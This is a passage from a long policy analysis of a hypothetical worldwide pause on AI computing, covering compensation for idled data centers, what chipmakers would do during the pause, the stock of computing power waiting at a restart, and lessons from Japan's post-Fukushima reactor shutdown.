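### Other ways to pay

| Scheme | Cost for the reference campus | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Full market value of lost use | $12 billion to $42 billion a year | Very expensive during a chip shortage |
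| Standby payments | $0.4 billion to $11.4 billion a year | Officials have to decide which losses count |
| Reverse auction | Up to $78 billion a year | Owners can hold out |
| Public purchase | $50 billion at first, then $7 billion to $24 billion after resale | Needs a huge sum immediately |
| Tax relief | Up to $0.6 billion a year | Little use to companies that have paid no tax |

In a reverse auction, owners compete by bidding the lowest payment they would accept to shut down, as owners of German hard coal plants did. This could work well for choosing which 10 or 20 percent of chips to switch off, but it would work badly for a 90 percent cut. If the rental price of a chip rose to $18 an hour, each reference campus still running could earn about $78 billion a year after running costs, so no owner would volunteer to shut down for much less. The government would need the power to close the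 remaining campuses without payment, as Germany had.

Auctioning permission to keep running would make more sense. At $18 an hour, the four reference campuses left after a 90 percent cut could together pay about $270 billion a year and still earn their usual $11 billion each. That would cover upkeep and interest at the other 36 more than twice over. The money would come from customers through higher prices, and the auction would raise less if a recession reduced demand. Countries would also have to share the proceeds, because the permitted chips might not be in the same places as the idle ones.

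Under public purchase, the government would buy the campuses and sell them after the pause. Buying 36 campuses at construction cost would take $1.8 trillion. The table shows the net cost per campus over two years, assuming that the government borrows at 4 percent and sells each campus at the values estimated earlier. That cost is $7 billion if nobody installs better chips and $24 billion if chips become obsolete quickly. Public ownership would also remove any dispute about seals and access. But a government that owned most of the world's AI chips might find military uses for them, which is what Buterin worries about.

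Tax relief would mostly help the richest companies. US law already lets businesses deduct the whole cost of new chips in the first year, so faster depreciation would add nothing. Congress could let owners set losses from the pause against earlier profits, as it did during the Covid pandemic. At the 21 percent corporate tax rate, a $2.8 billion loss would bring a refund of about $590 million, but a neocloud that had never paid much tax would get almost nothing.

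### Would compensation encourage overbuilding?

If owners expect the government to cover their losses, they may build too much. Lawrence Blume, Daniel Rubinfeld and Perry Shapiro showed this for land in *The Taking of Land* (1984). Suppose a government might need a plot for a road. If it promises to pay the full value of any house on the plot, the owner has no reason to consider the risk of demolition when deciding what to build. The owner does have to consider that risk if the government pays nothing, or pays a sum that doesn't depend on what is built.

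The same reasoning applies to a data center. Suppose a new campus would earn its owner $1.5 billion more than it cost, but there is a 10 percent chance of a pause that would cost the owner $21 billion. The expected loss is $2.1 billion, so an uncompensated owner wouldn't build. An owner who expected full compensation would build and leave taxpayers with the risk. The extra chips would also make the pause harder to enforce.

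Blume and his colleagues did not rule out compensation, which can insure owners who can't buy coverage elsewhere and can stop a government from treating other people's property as free. But in *Tahoe-Sierra*, the Supreme Court worried that officials who had to pay for every delay would rush their plans or abandon temporary bans.

Owners who expect no compensation are also likely to fight harder. Hill County, Texas, adopted a one-year ban on new data centers in 2026. The developer RCM Hill had spent 16 months and more than $1 million on its project, according to Lakelander's *Developer sues over data center moratorium* (2026). It sued for $100 million, naming the county and the three members of its governing body who had voted for the ban. The county repealed the ban two weeks after adopting it, and the developer dropped the case in exchange for $100,000 in legal fees, according to WilmerHale's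 *Using Temporary Pauses to Develop Permanent Regulation*. Texas counties have unusually weak powers over land use, which may explain the quick repeal better than the takings claim does.

Other developers have also sued. In North Carolina, ECO TIP West is challenging Chatham County's ban after spending more than $11 million on a planned 750-megawatt site, according to WilmerHale. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A South Jersey town banned data centers* (2026) reports that another developer sued for $300 million after Monroe Township, New Jersey, banned data centers. All these projects were still at the planning stage, and the owner of a finished $50 billion campus would have far more to lose and far more money to spend on a lawsuit.

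### Cut-off dates and caps

Governments could compensate existing owners without rewarding new construction by paying only for investments made before a cut-off date. Germany's constitutional court similarly protected only investments made before the policy changed in March 2011. The date shouldn't be in the future, because companies would hurry to install chips before it arrived.

With computing power growing 3.3-fold a year, a cut-off date one year before the pause would exclude about 70 percent of the stock and reduce the yearly cost of upkeep and interest from $101 billion to about $30 billion. The excluded chips would be the newest, whose owners usually have the most debt and the most earnings to lose. But those owners would have had a year's warning, and their lenders could have charged more for the risk.

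A cap on total spending would protect taxpayers but wouldn't stop overbuilding by itself, since each owner could still get a bigger share by adding chips. Governments could instead base each owner's payment on the computing power it had registered by the cut-off date. At $2,250 a year per H100-equivalent, the reference campus would receive its $2.8 billion and nothing for chips it added later. Undeclared chips wouldn't qualify either, so owners would have a reason to register their hardware before anyone ordered a pause.

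## What happens to chip production, and how much computing power waits at the restart?

A cut-off date would discourage data center owners from buying more chips, but chipmakers lose money when their factories sit idle, so they would look for ways to keep them running. If they made accelerators at a constant rate through a two-year pause, the world would restart with more than twice the computing power it had before, compared with about the same amount if they stopped. The best course is probably to stop making accelerators but let the factories make chips for phones, cars and ordinary computers.

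### How companies make accelerators

Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei design accelerators but mostly pay other companies to manufacture them. A chip factory, or fab, makes the logic chips, which do the arithmetic. It builds them on silicon wafers in hundreds of steps over three or four months. Memory companies stack thin memory chips to make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the most expensive part of an accelerator. A packaging plant joins the logic and memory, and electronics companies build the packaged chips into servers.

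| Stage | Who controls it | What else the capacity could make |
|---|---|---|
| Logic chips | TSMC, for nearly all designers except Huawei | Processors for phones and computers |
| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | Ordinary memory |
| Advanced packaging | Mainly TSMC | Not much on the same scale |
| Server assembly | Foxconn, Quanta, Wistron and others | Ordinary servers |

All the leading fabs depend on ASML, a Dutch company and the only maker of the machines that print the finest chip features, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). Huawei has a separate supply chain because of American export controls and accounted for about 6 percent of AI chips in 2025. Scher and colleagues estimate that only two or three plants run the TSMC process behind most AI chips.

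An order to stop production would leave many unfinished chips in the factories, because a blank wafer probably takes four to six months to become a finished accelerator. If companies completed them all, they would add 20 to 30 percent to the world's stock. Closing the packaging plants first would prevent this.

Many of the companies' costs would continue too. Fabs have to pay their engineers and keep their air clean, and their machines lose value even when idle. Nvidia owns no fabs, but as of October 2025 it had promised its suppliers about $50 billion for inventory and capacity.

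### Storing chips, switching production or halting it

| Course | Who pays | First new accelerators after the pause |
|---|---|---|
| Keep producing into storage | Probably governments, at $130 billion a year or more | Already waiting |
| Switch to other chips | Chipmakers, partly repaid by other sales | 4 to 6 months |
| Halt the factories | Chipmakers, unless governments compensate them | 6 to 12 months, perhaps longer |

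Few private buyers would pay full price for chips they couldn't use and that might be outdated by the time they could. Governments could keep the factories running for less by paying only the cost of production. Epoch AI estimates that components and final assembly cost about $53 billion for the accelerators that four large designers produced in 2025. If output grew 2.5-fold in 2026 and costs rose in proportion, another year of production at the 2026 level would cost about $130 billion, and the rise in memory prices could easily push that higher.

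Governments that chose storage could keep the logic chips and memory chips apart. Taiwan could hold the logic chips and South Korea much of the memory, and neither would have a usable accelerator until a packaging plant combined the two kinds of chip. This would make theft less dangerous and give both countries a say in the restart, though packaging the stockpile afterwards would take many months.

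Switching to other chips would keep the engineers employed and the machines in working order. TSMC said that accelerators made up a mid-teens percentage of its revenue in 2024 and that it expected revenue from them to double in 2025. Other customers could take some of the accelerator capacity, but probably not all of it at the same price. Memory would be easier to switch. Micron estimates that HBM needs about three times as much wafer area as the same amount of ordinary memory, so switching to ordinary memory would ease the shortage that AI has caused for makers of phones, cars and game consoles. The packaging lines would mostly stand idle.

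### What happened when two fabs stopped

On 16 February 2021, during the Texas freeze, Austin's electricity utility made Samsung shut down its chip factory in the city. Power returned within about a week, but production wasn't close to normal until the end of March. The shutdown affected about 71,000 wafers, and Samsung estimated its losses at 300 billion to 400 billion won ($270 million to $360 million).

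Renesas had a harder time at its Naka plant in Japan, which made control chips for many of the world's carmakers. The earthquake of 11 March 2011 damaged the building and its equipment. Carmakers and suppliers sent people to help, up to 2,500 a day, and Renesas restarted production on 1 June. Supply returned to its earlier level around the end of September, more than six months after the earthquake.

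A planned halt should go better than either of these. Staff could finish the wafers already in production, clear the chemicals from the pipes and keep the clean rooms running. But a two-year pause would last much longer, and no leading-edge fab seems to have restarted after standing idle that long. Engineers would have to test and adjust each machine again, and many of the people who knew how might have left. The table's 6 to 12 months includes one and a half to six months to restart the fab and another four to six to make the first accelerators.

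Even a smooth halt would be expensive. A leading-edge fab costs around $20 billion. If $15 billion of that is machinery with a five-year life, the owner loses $3 billion a year in depreciation, before wages.

### How many chips would be waiting?

Suppose the world's stock of computing power was growing *g*-fold a year before the pause. Over the last year, the factories must have added a fraction 1 − 1/*g* of the final stock. If nobody retires any chips, the stock after *T* years, as a multiple of the stock at the start of the pause, is

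1 if production halts

1 + *T*(1 − 1/*g*) if yearly output stays constant

*g*^*T* if growth continues

If the stock of computing power doubles every year, half of it was added in the past year. Two more years of production at the past year's rate would double the stock, while two more years of growth at the same pace would quadruple it.

Epoch AI's latest growth estimate is lower than the 3.3-fold a year in its *AI chip production*. Its *AI chips* reports that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, and that total capacity recently grew 2.6-fold in a year. Epoch AI also sees signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and may only reflect the wait for Nvidia's Rubin chips.

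| Growth before the pause | Production halts | Output stays constant | Growth continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold a year (illustration) | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2.5-fold a year (latest estimate) | 1 | 2.2 | 6.3 |
| 3.3-fold a year (earlier estimate) | 1 | 2.4 | 10.9 |

The table shows the stock after a two-year pause. "Constant" means that factories keep producing at their average rate from the last year before the pause. If they instead kept up the higher rate they had reached on the last day before the pause, a stock that had been growing 2.5-fold a year would end up 2.8 times as large as when the pause began.

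The slower growth also suggests the world will have about 40 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, not 50 million. If so, the earlier worldwide cost estimates are about a quarter too high, but these multiples don't change.

Not all of this computing power would be ready to use. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts chips on delivery, and some then wait months for a place in a data center. After two years of constant output, the stored chips would take another two years to install at the pre-pause pace, or one year at twice that pace. After two years of continued growth, installing them would take more than four years even at twice the pre-pause pace. But if builders finished new data halls during the pause and installed the chips there, the owners might need only weeks to start them. A pause that allows chip production should therefore not allow the new chips to be installed.

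### Better chips and better software

Chip designers could keep working during a pause even if the factories closed. Epoch AI finds that the computing power a dollar buys has doubled about every two and a half years. At that rate, the same money would buy about 1.7 times as much computing power after a two-year pause. Some of the past gains came from using less precise numbers in calculations, which can't go much further.

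If the factories kept running, they could also stockpile newly designed chips. Performance per chip has grown about 1.6-fold a year. If that continued and the factories made the same number of chips each year, the stock of computing power after two years would be 3.5 times its original size, compared with 2.2 times if the chips didn't improve.

Software progress could matter more than either. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Even at the low end, two years of progress would let developers do with one chip what used to take nine. Together with constant chip production, that would be like having 20 times the original stock of chips.

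A soft pause would slow this progress, because researchers need computing power to test their ideas, but it is hard to say by how much. A cap on large training runs would slow it less, since researchers could still run many small experiments.

### Would the restart bring a dangerous jump?

The essay *AI pause will likely backfire*, written when GPT-4 was the leading model, argues that a pause could make AI more dangerous. If governments stopped AI development but not hardware research, better hardware would accumulate, and developers could train much more powerful models as soon as governments lifted the pause. Researchers would then have less time to study the models at each new level of ability and correct their faults before the next level arrived. The essay argues that lifting the pause gradually would help only partly, because the hardware that developers could legally use would still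 improve faster than it would have without a pause. It adds that politicians would be unlikely to follow a careful schedule.

A commenter on the forum LessWrong estimated that the largest training run could be about 32,000 times as powerful after three years. The estimate assumes that a billion dollars would buy 64 times as much computing power, better algorithms would multiply its effect by another 64, and companies would be willing to spend 8 times as much. The hardware figure looks far too high. Epoch AI's trend implies that a dollar would buy only 2.3 times as much computing power after three years. The total increase would still be about 1,200-fold, with most of it coming from software and spending.

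The comment appeared under the post *Against argument from overhang risk*, which argues that a pause would also slow the work that could lead to a jump at the restart, because companies would invest less in hardware research and new factories, and fewer people would enter the field. It adds that catching up would take time because many of these steps depend on one another. Critics in the comments replied that people would still want chips to run existing models, and that cuts to hardware research would take years to have much effect.

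A 90 percent soft pause weakens the first of those objections, because most existing models would have nowhere to run. The second is stronger, since one or two years is probably too short for lower investment to change the chips on sale at the restart, and chips already in storage need no new investment. So the reply works fairly well if production halts, but poorly if governments stockpile new accelerators.

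Developers might also need time to learn how to use so much computing power. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* compares two simple models of what happens after a pause. In one, developers quickly catch up to where they would have been. In the other, progress resumes at its old speed and developers never make up the lost time. The actual outcome would probably fall between the two, because a company learns from each training run how to do a bigger one.

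A sudden catch-up after a pause has little historical precedent. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* describes a search through several hundred graphs of technological progress. The closest match was the land speed record, which stalled around the Second World War and then rose very quickly from 1963, once drivers could get jet engines. Engineers had kept improving those engines for aircraft. AI chips have fewer buyers outside AI, so a ban on AI should slow their development more. These results are reassuring about pauses in general, but they include no case in which governments stockpiled the key input and then released it all at once.

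### MIRI's controls on production

Under the MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues, inspectors would monitor logic chips and high-bandwidth memory from fabrication through testing, packaging and assembly to installation in a declared data center. AI chips have large amounts of fast memory and specialized circuits, so inspectors could tell them from phone chips. A factory that inspectors couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The countries leading the agreement could also limit yearly production, allowing for replacements and modest growth but not a stockpile.

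The draft is stricter about chipmaking machines than about chips. Member countries could normally trade chips with one another, but selling chipmaking machines to a member would need unanimous approval from the leading countries. A country that left the agreement with a stock of chips would have an advantage for a few years, but one with its own factories could keep making more. If monitoring proved impossible, Scher and colleagues would consider banning all new AI chips.

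Barnett and colleagues describe such a ban as a separate plan, the Chip Production Moratorium, which would stop the production of new AI chips worldwide. This is feasible because advanced fabs are few, expensive and fragile. Rival governments could use satellite images and electricity use to check that a fab is closed. Barnett and colleagues rate the technology for verifying a closed fab as highly ready, but the technology for inspecting a running one as only medium, so a complete halt would be easier to verify than a switch to other chips. Inspectors could make a switch easier to verify by watching the packaging plants, which would have little reason to handle high-bandwidth memory (HBM) except to make AI chips.

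Barnett and colleagues suggest that the moratorium might delay dangerous AI by decades even without limits on existing chips or research. That seems too optimistic now. They published the plan in mid-2025, and the world's stock of chips has since grown roughly fivefold. If software kept improving even threefold a year, after ten years the remaining chips could do the work of 59,000 times as many. Barnett's later paper concludes that governments would probably need to restrict some research to restrain AI for more than a few months. For a pause of one or two years, though, a moratorium would be useful because it would prevent a stockpile of chips.

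### Releasing the chips in stages

A release schedule can work if production has stayed constant. Suppose governments let the original chips restart and then release the stored ones evenly over two years, while factories keep producing at the same rate. The stock of running chips would grow 2.2-fold in the first year, a little more slowly than before the pause, and about 1.5-fold in the second. Releasing everything at once would produce the first year's growth as soon as owners had installed the chips, and would lower the rents that existing owners could charge.

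If production had kept growing throughout the pause, governments would have to limit it as well as release the stored chips in stages. Factories would by then be making almost four times the original stock each year, so new chips alone would push growth above its old rate.

They could also restart the existing data centers in stages, but that would cost owners more. If four of the 36 idle reference campuses restarted on the first day and four more each month, the last four would wait eight months, and the average wait would be four months. The owners would lose about another $130 billion in total. A shortage of engineers would cause some of that delay anyway.

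It may be better to let all the old chips restart but limit the size of training runs. AI Impacts suggests raising the limit gradually instead of removing it all at once. Owners could then earn money from existing services while developers increased the size of their training runs in smaller steps. A limit also covers a risk that a release schedule misses, which is that a leading developer could rent a larger share of the existing chips and train a much bigger model. There is room for this even if the total stock hasn't grown, because the leading developers use less than half of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*.

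The first limit on the size of training runs after the restart would have to account for better software. If software became three times as efficient each year, then after two years a run one ninth the size of the largest before the pause could produce an equally capable model. Governments could set the first limit at that size and raise it every few months if safety tests went well. Inspectors with free access to the sites could probably enforce the limit, because any run above it would be very large.

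## What did Japan's idled nuclear fleet cost, and how did it restart?

A schedule for restarting data centers only works if somebody approves each restart on time. Japan's nuclear reactors show how long approval can take. In March 2011 the country had 54 reactors, which produced about 30 percent of its electricity. Fourteen months later none was running, and by late 2026 only 15 had restarted. The government estimated that the replacement fuel cost about 0.7 percent of GDP a year at the peak. Electricity customers paid most of it.

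### How the reactors stopped

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami knocked out the power supply at Fukushima Daiichi, a plant owned by the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), and three reactor cores melted. Eleven reactors at four plants had shut down automatically when the earthquake struck. In May, Prime Minister Naoto Kan asked Chubu Electric to stop its Hamaoka plant because seismologists expected a large earthquake nearby. He had no legal power to order this, but the company agreed.

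The other reactors went offline without any order to close. Japanese reactors have to stop for inspection about every 13 months, and *電源別コスト実績評価と電気事業財務への影響* (山口, 2013) shows that they stopped one after another and stayed off. Kan's government had demanded new stress tests, and local governors were reluctant to agree to restarts. The last running reactor, Tomari-3, stopped on 5 May 2012.

Kansai Electric restarted two reactors at Ohi that July, after the government warned of power shortages in western Japan. After the reactors stopped for inspection in September 2013, the country had no nuclear power for almost two years.

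The old regulator had belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. An independent Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) replaced it in September 2012, and the NRA's safety standards took effect on 8 July 2013. Four utilities applied to restart ten reactors that day. The first of these, Sendai-1, restarted in August 2015.

| What became of the 54 reactors | Number |
|---|---|
| Restarted | 15 |
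| Approved but not restarted | 3 |
| Under review | 4 |
| Application rejected or withdrawn | 3 |
| Owner never applied | 8 |
| Closed for good | 21, including 6 at Fukushima Daiichi |

Most of these numbers come from *Current Status of Nuclear Power Plants in Japan* (2026), by the industry association JAIF. *Mapa de las centrales nucleares de Japón en 2026* (2026) reports that Chubu Electric withdrew two Hamaoka applications in September 2026 after admitting it had falsified earthquake data, and the table takes this into account. Outside Fukushima Daiichi, owners have closed as many reactors as they have restarted. Many of the closed reactors were old or small, and the required upgrades would not have been worth the cost.

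### The fuel bill

Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) estimated the cost of the extra fuel by assuming that gas, oil and coal plants had replaced the reactors' usual output. METI's estimate was ¥2.3 trillion for the year from April 2011 and ¥3.6 trillion ($35 billion) two years later.

The Japan Renewable Energy Foundation, which promotes renewable power and later became the Renewable Energy Institute, thought these figures far too high. The foundation's 2014 paper, *Is the Shutdown of Nuclear Reactors Really Costing 3.6 Trillion Yen?*, subtracted the fuel that people had saved by using less electricity, and then the effect of higher fuel prices. Wakeyama (2015), in a paper of the same title, and the Renewable Energy Institute (2016) updated the estimate.

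| Year from April | METI | Foundation, after electricity saving | Foundation, also without higher fuel prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | ¥2.3 trillion | | |
| 2012 | ¥3.1 trillion | | |
| 2013 | ¥3.6 trillion | ¥2.4 trillion | ¥1.6 trillion |
| 2014 | ¥3.4 trillion | ¥1.8 trillion | About ¥1 trillion |
| 2015 | ¥1.8 trillion | ¥0.9 trillion | |

The foundation's figures are closer to the actual rise in the fuel bill, but METI's method is better for estimating the cost of idling. If the reactors had been running, utilities could have burned less gas and oil even after their customers had cut back, and each tonne avoided would have saved more money when prices were high. The exception is electricity that people saved only because the reactors were off. Those savings reduced the fuel bill, but they also meant awkward factory shifts and hot offices, which neither estimate includes.

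Even by METI's figure, the extra fuel accounted for less than a third of Japan's ¥11.5 trillion trade deficit in fiscal 2013. World Nuclear News' *Japan continues to count cost of idled reactors* nevertheless attributed most of the deficit to these fuel costs, directly or indirectly.

### Upkeep, losses and upgrades

Nine utilities needed about ¥1.2 trillion a year to maintain their idle reactors, according to a METI estimate reported by The Japan Times (2013). They couldn't quickly cut staff or write off depreciation. The Citizens' Nuclear Information Center, which opposes nuclear power, later calculated a similar figure from the companies' accounts. Its *何も生み出さなかった10兆円* (2020) attributes ¥10.4 trillion of costs over nine years, or almost ¥1.2 trillion a year, to plants that were producing nothing. These costs shouldn't be added to the fuel bill, because a running reactor also needs staff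 and repairs.

The utilities couldn't pass on all of these costs at once. The Japan Times (2012) reported that METI expected the net assets of Kansai, Shikoku and Kyushu Electric to fall steeply. In the year to March 2013, Kyushu Electric lost ¥332 billion and Kansai Electric ¥243 billion. Most of the utilities then raised their rates. By fiscal 2014, average electricity prices were about 25 percent higher for households and 38 percent higher for industry than before the accident, although higher fuel prices would have caused part of that increase anyway.

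Safety upgrades had cost more than ¥5 trillion by 2020, according to press tallies. They protect reactors against earthquakes, tsunamis and terrorism, so their cost is due more to the new standards than to the idling. The Japan Times (2016) put the cost of compensation, decommissioning and the rest of the cleanup after the accident at more than ¥20 trillion. Japan would have had to pay this even if every other reactor had kept running.

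Japan didn't compensate utilities for idle reactors, unlike Germany, which paid for some of the nuclear output it cancelled, but the state helped them in other ways. It took control of TEPCO in 2012 with ¥1 trillion of new capital, mainly because of the accident. In 2014 the state-owned Development Bank of Japan put ¥150 billion into Kyushu and Hokkaido Electric. METI also changed the accounting rules so that a utility closing a reactor could spread the loss over years and recover it from customers. Since 2020 some of that money has come from a charge for using the grid, so customers of companies that never owned a reactor pay it too.

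### Did higher electricity prices kill people?

Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi looked for deaths caused by the price increases. Prices rose more in regions that had relied heavily on nuclear power, so they could compare changes in electricity use and cold-weather deaths across regions. People facing bigger increases used less electricity, and more of them died when it was very cold, presumably because they heated their homes less.

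Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi estimated in an early version of *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019) that halting nuclear power caused at least 1,280 extra deaths in 21 large cities between 2011 and 2014. Those cities held 28 percent of the population, so the national total would be about 4,600 if the rest of the country responded the same way. The researchers compared the deaths with an estimated 1,232 from the evacuation around Fukushima, and concluded that the shutdown had probably killed more people than the accident.

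That comparison doesn't settle whether the shutdown was a mistake. The shutdown reduced the risk of another accident while the reactors still fell short of the new standards, and the first accident's death toll is a poor measure of that risk. The abstract of the published version, *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2021), keeps the finding about cold weather but drops the comparison.

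It is also hard to separate the effect of prices from the effect of the government's appeals to save electricity. In *Energy Saving May Kill* (2023), Guojun He and Takanao Tanaka found that the appeals increased deaths on very hot days and explained most of the saving, rather than prices. Both studies suggest that using less electricity led to deaths, though they disagree about why people used less. Neither total includes deaths from the extra air pollution, so the real toll could be higher.

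### How Japan kept the lights on

The earthquake damaged other power stations as well as the reactors, and TEPCO imposed rolling blackouts for about two weeks afterward. Japan had no further planned blackouts during the shutdown. Utilities ran their fossil plants harder and brought old ones back into service. By the 2012 fiscal year, nuclear power's share of generation had fallen to 2 percent and fossil fuels supplied about 90 percent, according to 山口.

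Customers also used less electricity. In the summer of 2011, the government ordered large users around Tokyo and in the northeast to cut peak demand by 15 percent. TEPCO's daily peak fell by about 20 percent (高橋, 2012, *2030年原発ゼロへ向けたシナリオ*). The next summer, Kansai Electric's peak was 13 percent below its 2010 level even without a compulsory order. Offices turned down their air conditioning, and some factories moved shifts to weekends.

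People accepted this partly because they had just seen about 160,000 people leave their homes around Fukushima Daiichi. When the government approved the Ohi restart, tens of thousands protested outside the prime minister's office. Voters returned the pro-nuclear Liberal Democratic Party to power in December 2012, but it still took more than two and a half years to get a reactor running. In February 2023, after the war in Ukraine had pushed up energy prices, an Asahi Shimbun poll found majority support for restarts for the first time since the accident.

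### Why restarts took years

JAIF's dates show that the 15 restarted reactors took a median of about five years from application to commercial operation. Sendai-1 took 26 months. The three boiling-water reactors, the type at Fukushima Daiichi, each took about 11 years or more.

The new standards caused much of the delay. Utilities had to reassess the earthquake and tsunami hazards at each site, then build the protections those assessments required. Construction has often run late too. In October 2026 the owner of Tokai-2 delayed completion of its safety work from December 2026 to February 2029, mainly because it had to redesign a seawall after finding faulty concrete in the foundations, as 日本時事新聞's *東海第二原発の安全対策工事、終了を2029年2月に延期 防潮堤の設計変更で2年2か月遅れ* (2026) reports.

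Owners must also build a backup facility that could cool the reactor after a terrorist attack. In 2019 the NRA decided to shut down any reactor that missed the deadline for building one, and Sendai-1 stopped for several months in 2020 as a result. Ziegler's *Japan verlängert die Fristen für Anti-Terror-Anlagen in Atomkraftwerken* (2026) reports that the NRA extended the deadlines in August 2026, which saved a running reactor from another shutdown. But TEPCO's Kashiwazaki-Kariwa-7 still can't restart without the facility, and Haberler's *Japonya'da Kaşiwazaki-Kariwa 7. reaktörün faaliyeti bir yıldan fazla gecikecek* (2026) reports that construction problems will delay the restart by more than another year.

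Courts could also stop a reactor that the NRA had approved. In March 2016 a court in Otsu ordered Kansai Electric to stop Takahama-3 less than two weeks after it had returned to commercial operation. A higher court lifted the order a year later. Courts in Hiroshima twice halted Ikata-3.

Local governments cannot legally veto a restart, but in practice utilities wait for their consent. The NRA approved Kashiwazaki-Kariwa-6 in December 2017, then barred TEPCO from operating the plant for more than two years because of security failures. The governor of Niigata agreed to a restart only in November 2025. The prefecture had asked the national government for commitments on seven points, including better evacuation routes. A year later, none of the 88 planned road sites was finished, according to 日本時事新聞's *柏崎刈羽原発の再稼働で新潟県が確認した7項目、国が進捗を報告 避難路88か所は完了なし* (2026).

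The reactor had been off for almost 14 years when TEPCO restarted it in January 2026. TEPCO had to restart it again in February and March before it reached commercial operation in April. Many experienced operators had retired by then, and many of their successors had never run a reactor. Utilities trained the newer operators on simulators and sent some to working plants.

### What carries over to AI data centers

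The most useful lesson from Japan is that a shutdown continues by default if nobody decides to end it. Japan's reactors stayed off because each restart needed approval from people who had more to fear from an accident than from high electricity bills. Under Buterin's licence, chips would also stay off until all three bodies sign. A pause meant to last two years could last much longer if data centers had to meet safety standards that nobody had written when it began. The estimate of three to six weeks to restart a cold campus covers only the engineering, not the time needed for approval.

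Upkeep costs are also similar. Upkeep for about 46 gigawatts of reactors was ¥1.2 trillion a year, or roughly $250 million per gigawatt at the exchange rate of the time, compared with $360 million for a cold reference campus, though only the reactor figure includes depreciation. In both cases, upkeep costs much less than losing the output.

Japan's experience also shows that people will put up with an expensive shutdown for years if they understand the danger, but the Japanese public had seen the accident on television. An AI pause might have much less support if it began before any disaster. If it followed one, it might be hard to end.

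### What doesn't carry over

Japan's reactors lost far less value while idle than AI chips would. The 33 remaining reactors are about 35 years old on average, according to Renewable Energy Institute's *Japan’s Nuclear Power Targets from Impossible (2030) to Hardly Achievable (2040)* (2026), but their electricity still sells at the market price. Two idle years are 5 percent of a 40-year operating life. Under a law in force since June 2025, offline periods don't count toward the limit on a reactor's life, according to World Nuclear Association's *Japan*. An AI chip could lose a third to a half of its value in two years if other people kept installing better ones, and after 14 years it would be scrap.

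Japan also had a good substitute for nuclear power. Electricity from an old oil plant works as well as electricity from a reactor, so most customers noticed only the price. A 90 percent soft pause would shut down the substitutes for idled data centers too. Companies could go back to older software and human labour for some tasks, but a 20 percent cut in peak electricity demand is a poor guide to the effects of losing most of a service.

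The utilities' debts were also easier to carry. Each utility had a near-monopoly in its region and still earned revenue from selling electricity while its reactors were off, though it lost its profits. Regulators could let it raise its rates, and lenders expected the state to step in if that wasn't enough. A neocloud with all its chips idle would have no revenue, and the heavily indebted owner of the reference campus would miss a loan payment in the fifth month.

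Japan dealt with nine domestic companies that it already regulated. The owners of AI chips are in many countries, and some have customers, lenders and landlords in several more.

Acting alone helped Japan, because other countries could sell it gas. If every country had idled its reactors in 2011, gas would have cost far more. Foreign reactors also didn't make Japan's obsolete, and nobody abroad needed to check that Japan's were really off. If one country idled its AI chips while others kept theirs running, it could perhaps rent computing power from abroad, as Japan bought gas, but that would defeat the purpose of the pause, and its own chips would meanwhile fall behind newer ones.

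## Would the costs end a pause early?

An AI pause could end too soon, or it could last too long, as Japan's reactor shutdown did when it ran years longer than anyone had planned. Chip owners, lenders and customers would lose money from the first day, and many would press governments to restart the chips. The pressure would probably peak between about the fifth and twelfth months, when heavily indebted owners would be defaulting on their loans. Governments that had promised a two-year pause might then give in. They would need rules that make an early restart difficult without preventing one on time.

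### Why governments break promises like this one

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) showed that the best policy to announce may no longer be the best one to carry out when the time comes, a problem called time inconsistency. One of its examples is a flood plain where it would be better if nobody built houses. If people knew that the government would never build dams and levees there, they would stay away. But they expect the government to protect existing houses, so they build, and the government then pays for the levees.

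AI data centers are a bit like those houses. A government might want companies to believe it would idle their chips in an emergency, so that they build cautiously. But each new campus makes a pause more expensive and so makes the threat less believable, and a company that doubts the threat has little reason to hold back.

Kydland and Prescott's proof uses two periods. Let π₁ and π₂ be the government's policies in each period, and x₁ and x₂ what people do in response. *S* is the benefit to society, which depends on all four. People choose x₁ with the later policy in mind, so the best plan satisfies

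∂S/∂π₂ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂π₂) + (∂x₁/∂π₂)[∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂x₁)] = 0

The last term, which starts with ∂x₁/∂π₂, measures how the expected policy changes people's behavior in the first period. By the second period they have already acted, so a government choosing the best policy from then on ignores that term and picks a different π₂, even if it isn't short-sighted and its goals haven't changed.

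Suppose governments announce a two-year pause and everyone believes them. Chipmakers switch to other products, lenders agree to wait, and safety researchers start two-year projects. A year later, governments have already gained some of the benefit of those decisions, and ending the pause would avoid another year of losses. But if companies expect an early end, chipmakers will stockpile accelerators and developers will keep their teams ready for a large training run. The pause would then achieve less even if it lasted the full two years.

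Kydland and Prescott's argument works even if everyone judges the dangers correctly. In a real pause, people's judgment would probably change too. If the pause worked, there would be no disaster, and some people would conclude that there had never been much danger. Meanwhile, they could see the bankruptcies and feel the loss of the services.

The losses alone don't justify ending a pause halfway. If the safety work takes 24 months and is of little use until it is finished, then after 18 months a government can get the whole benefit for six more months of losses, compared with 24 at the start. The case for ending the pause early is stronger if the most useful work comes early, or if researchers are making no progress.

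So far, AI companies have mostly asked for the option to slow down. A July 2026 letter urged Washington to support tools that would let the world "pace" AI development. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune (2026) that many of the signers he had talked to didn't want a pause.

### What an idle campus gains by restarting

Money already spent on a campus is a sunk cost, which the owner can't recover by restarting. Sunk costs still matter, because they explain why restarting is so profitable. The monthly gain is

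revenue − (running cost − idle upkeep)

This formula doesn't include the $50 billion cost of building the reference campus, though that cost matters to someone deciding whether to build it.

| Reference campus, per month | Before it is built | Built, then idled |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue from running | $1,000 million | $1,000 million |
| Running cost | −$83 million | −$83 million |
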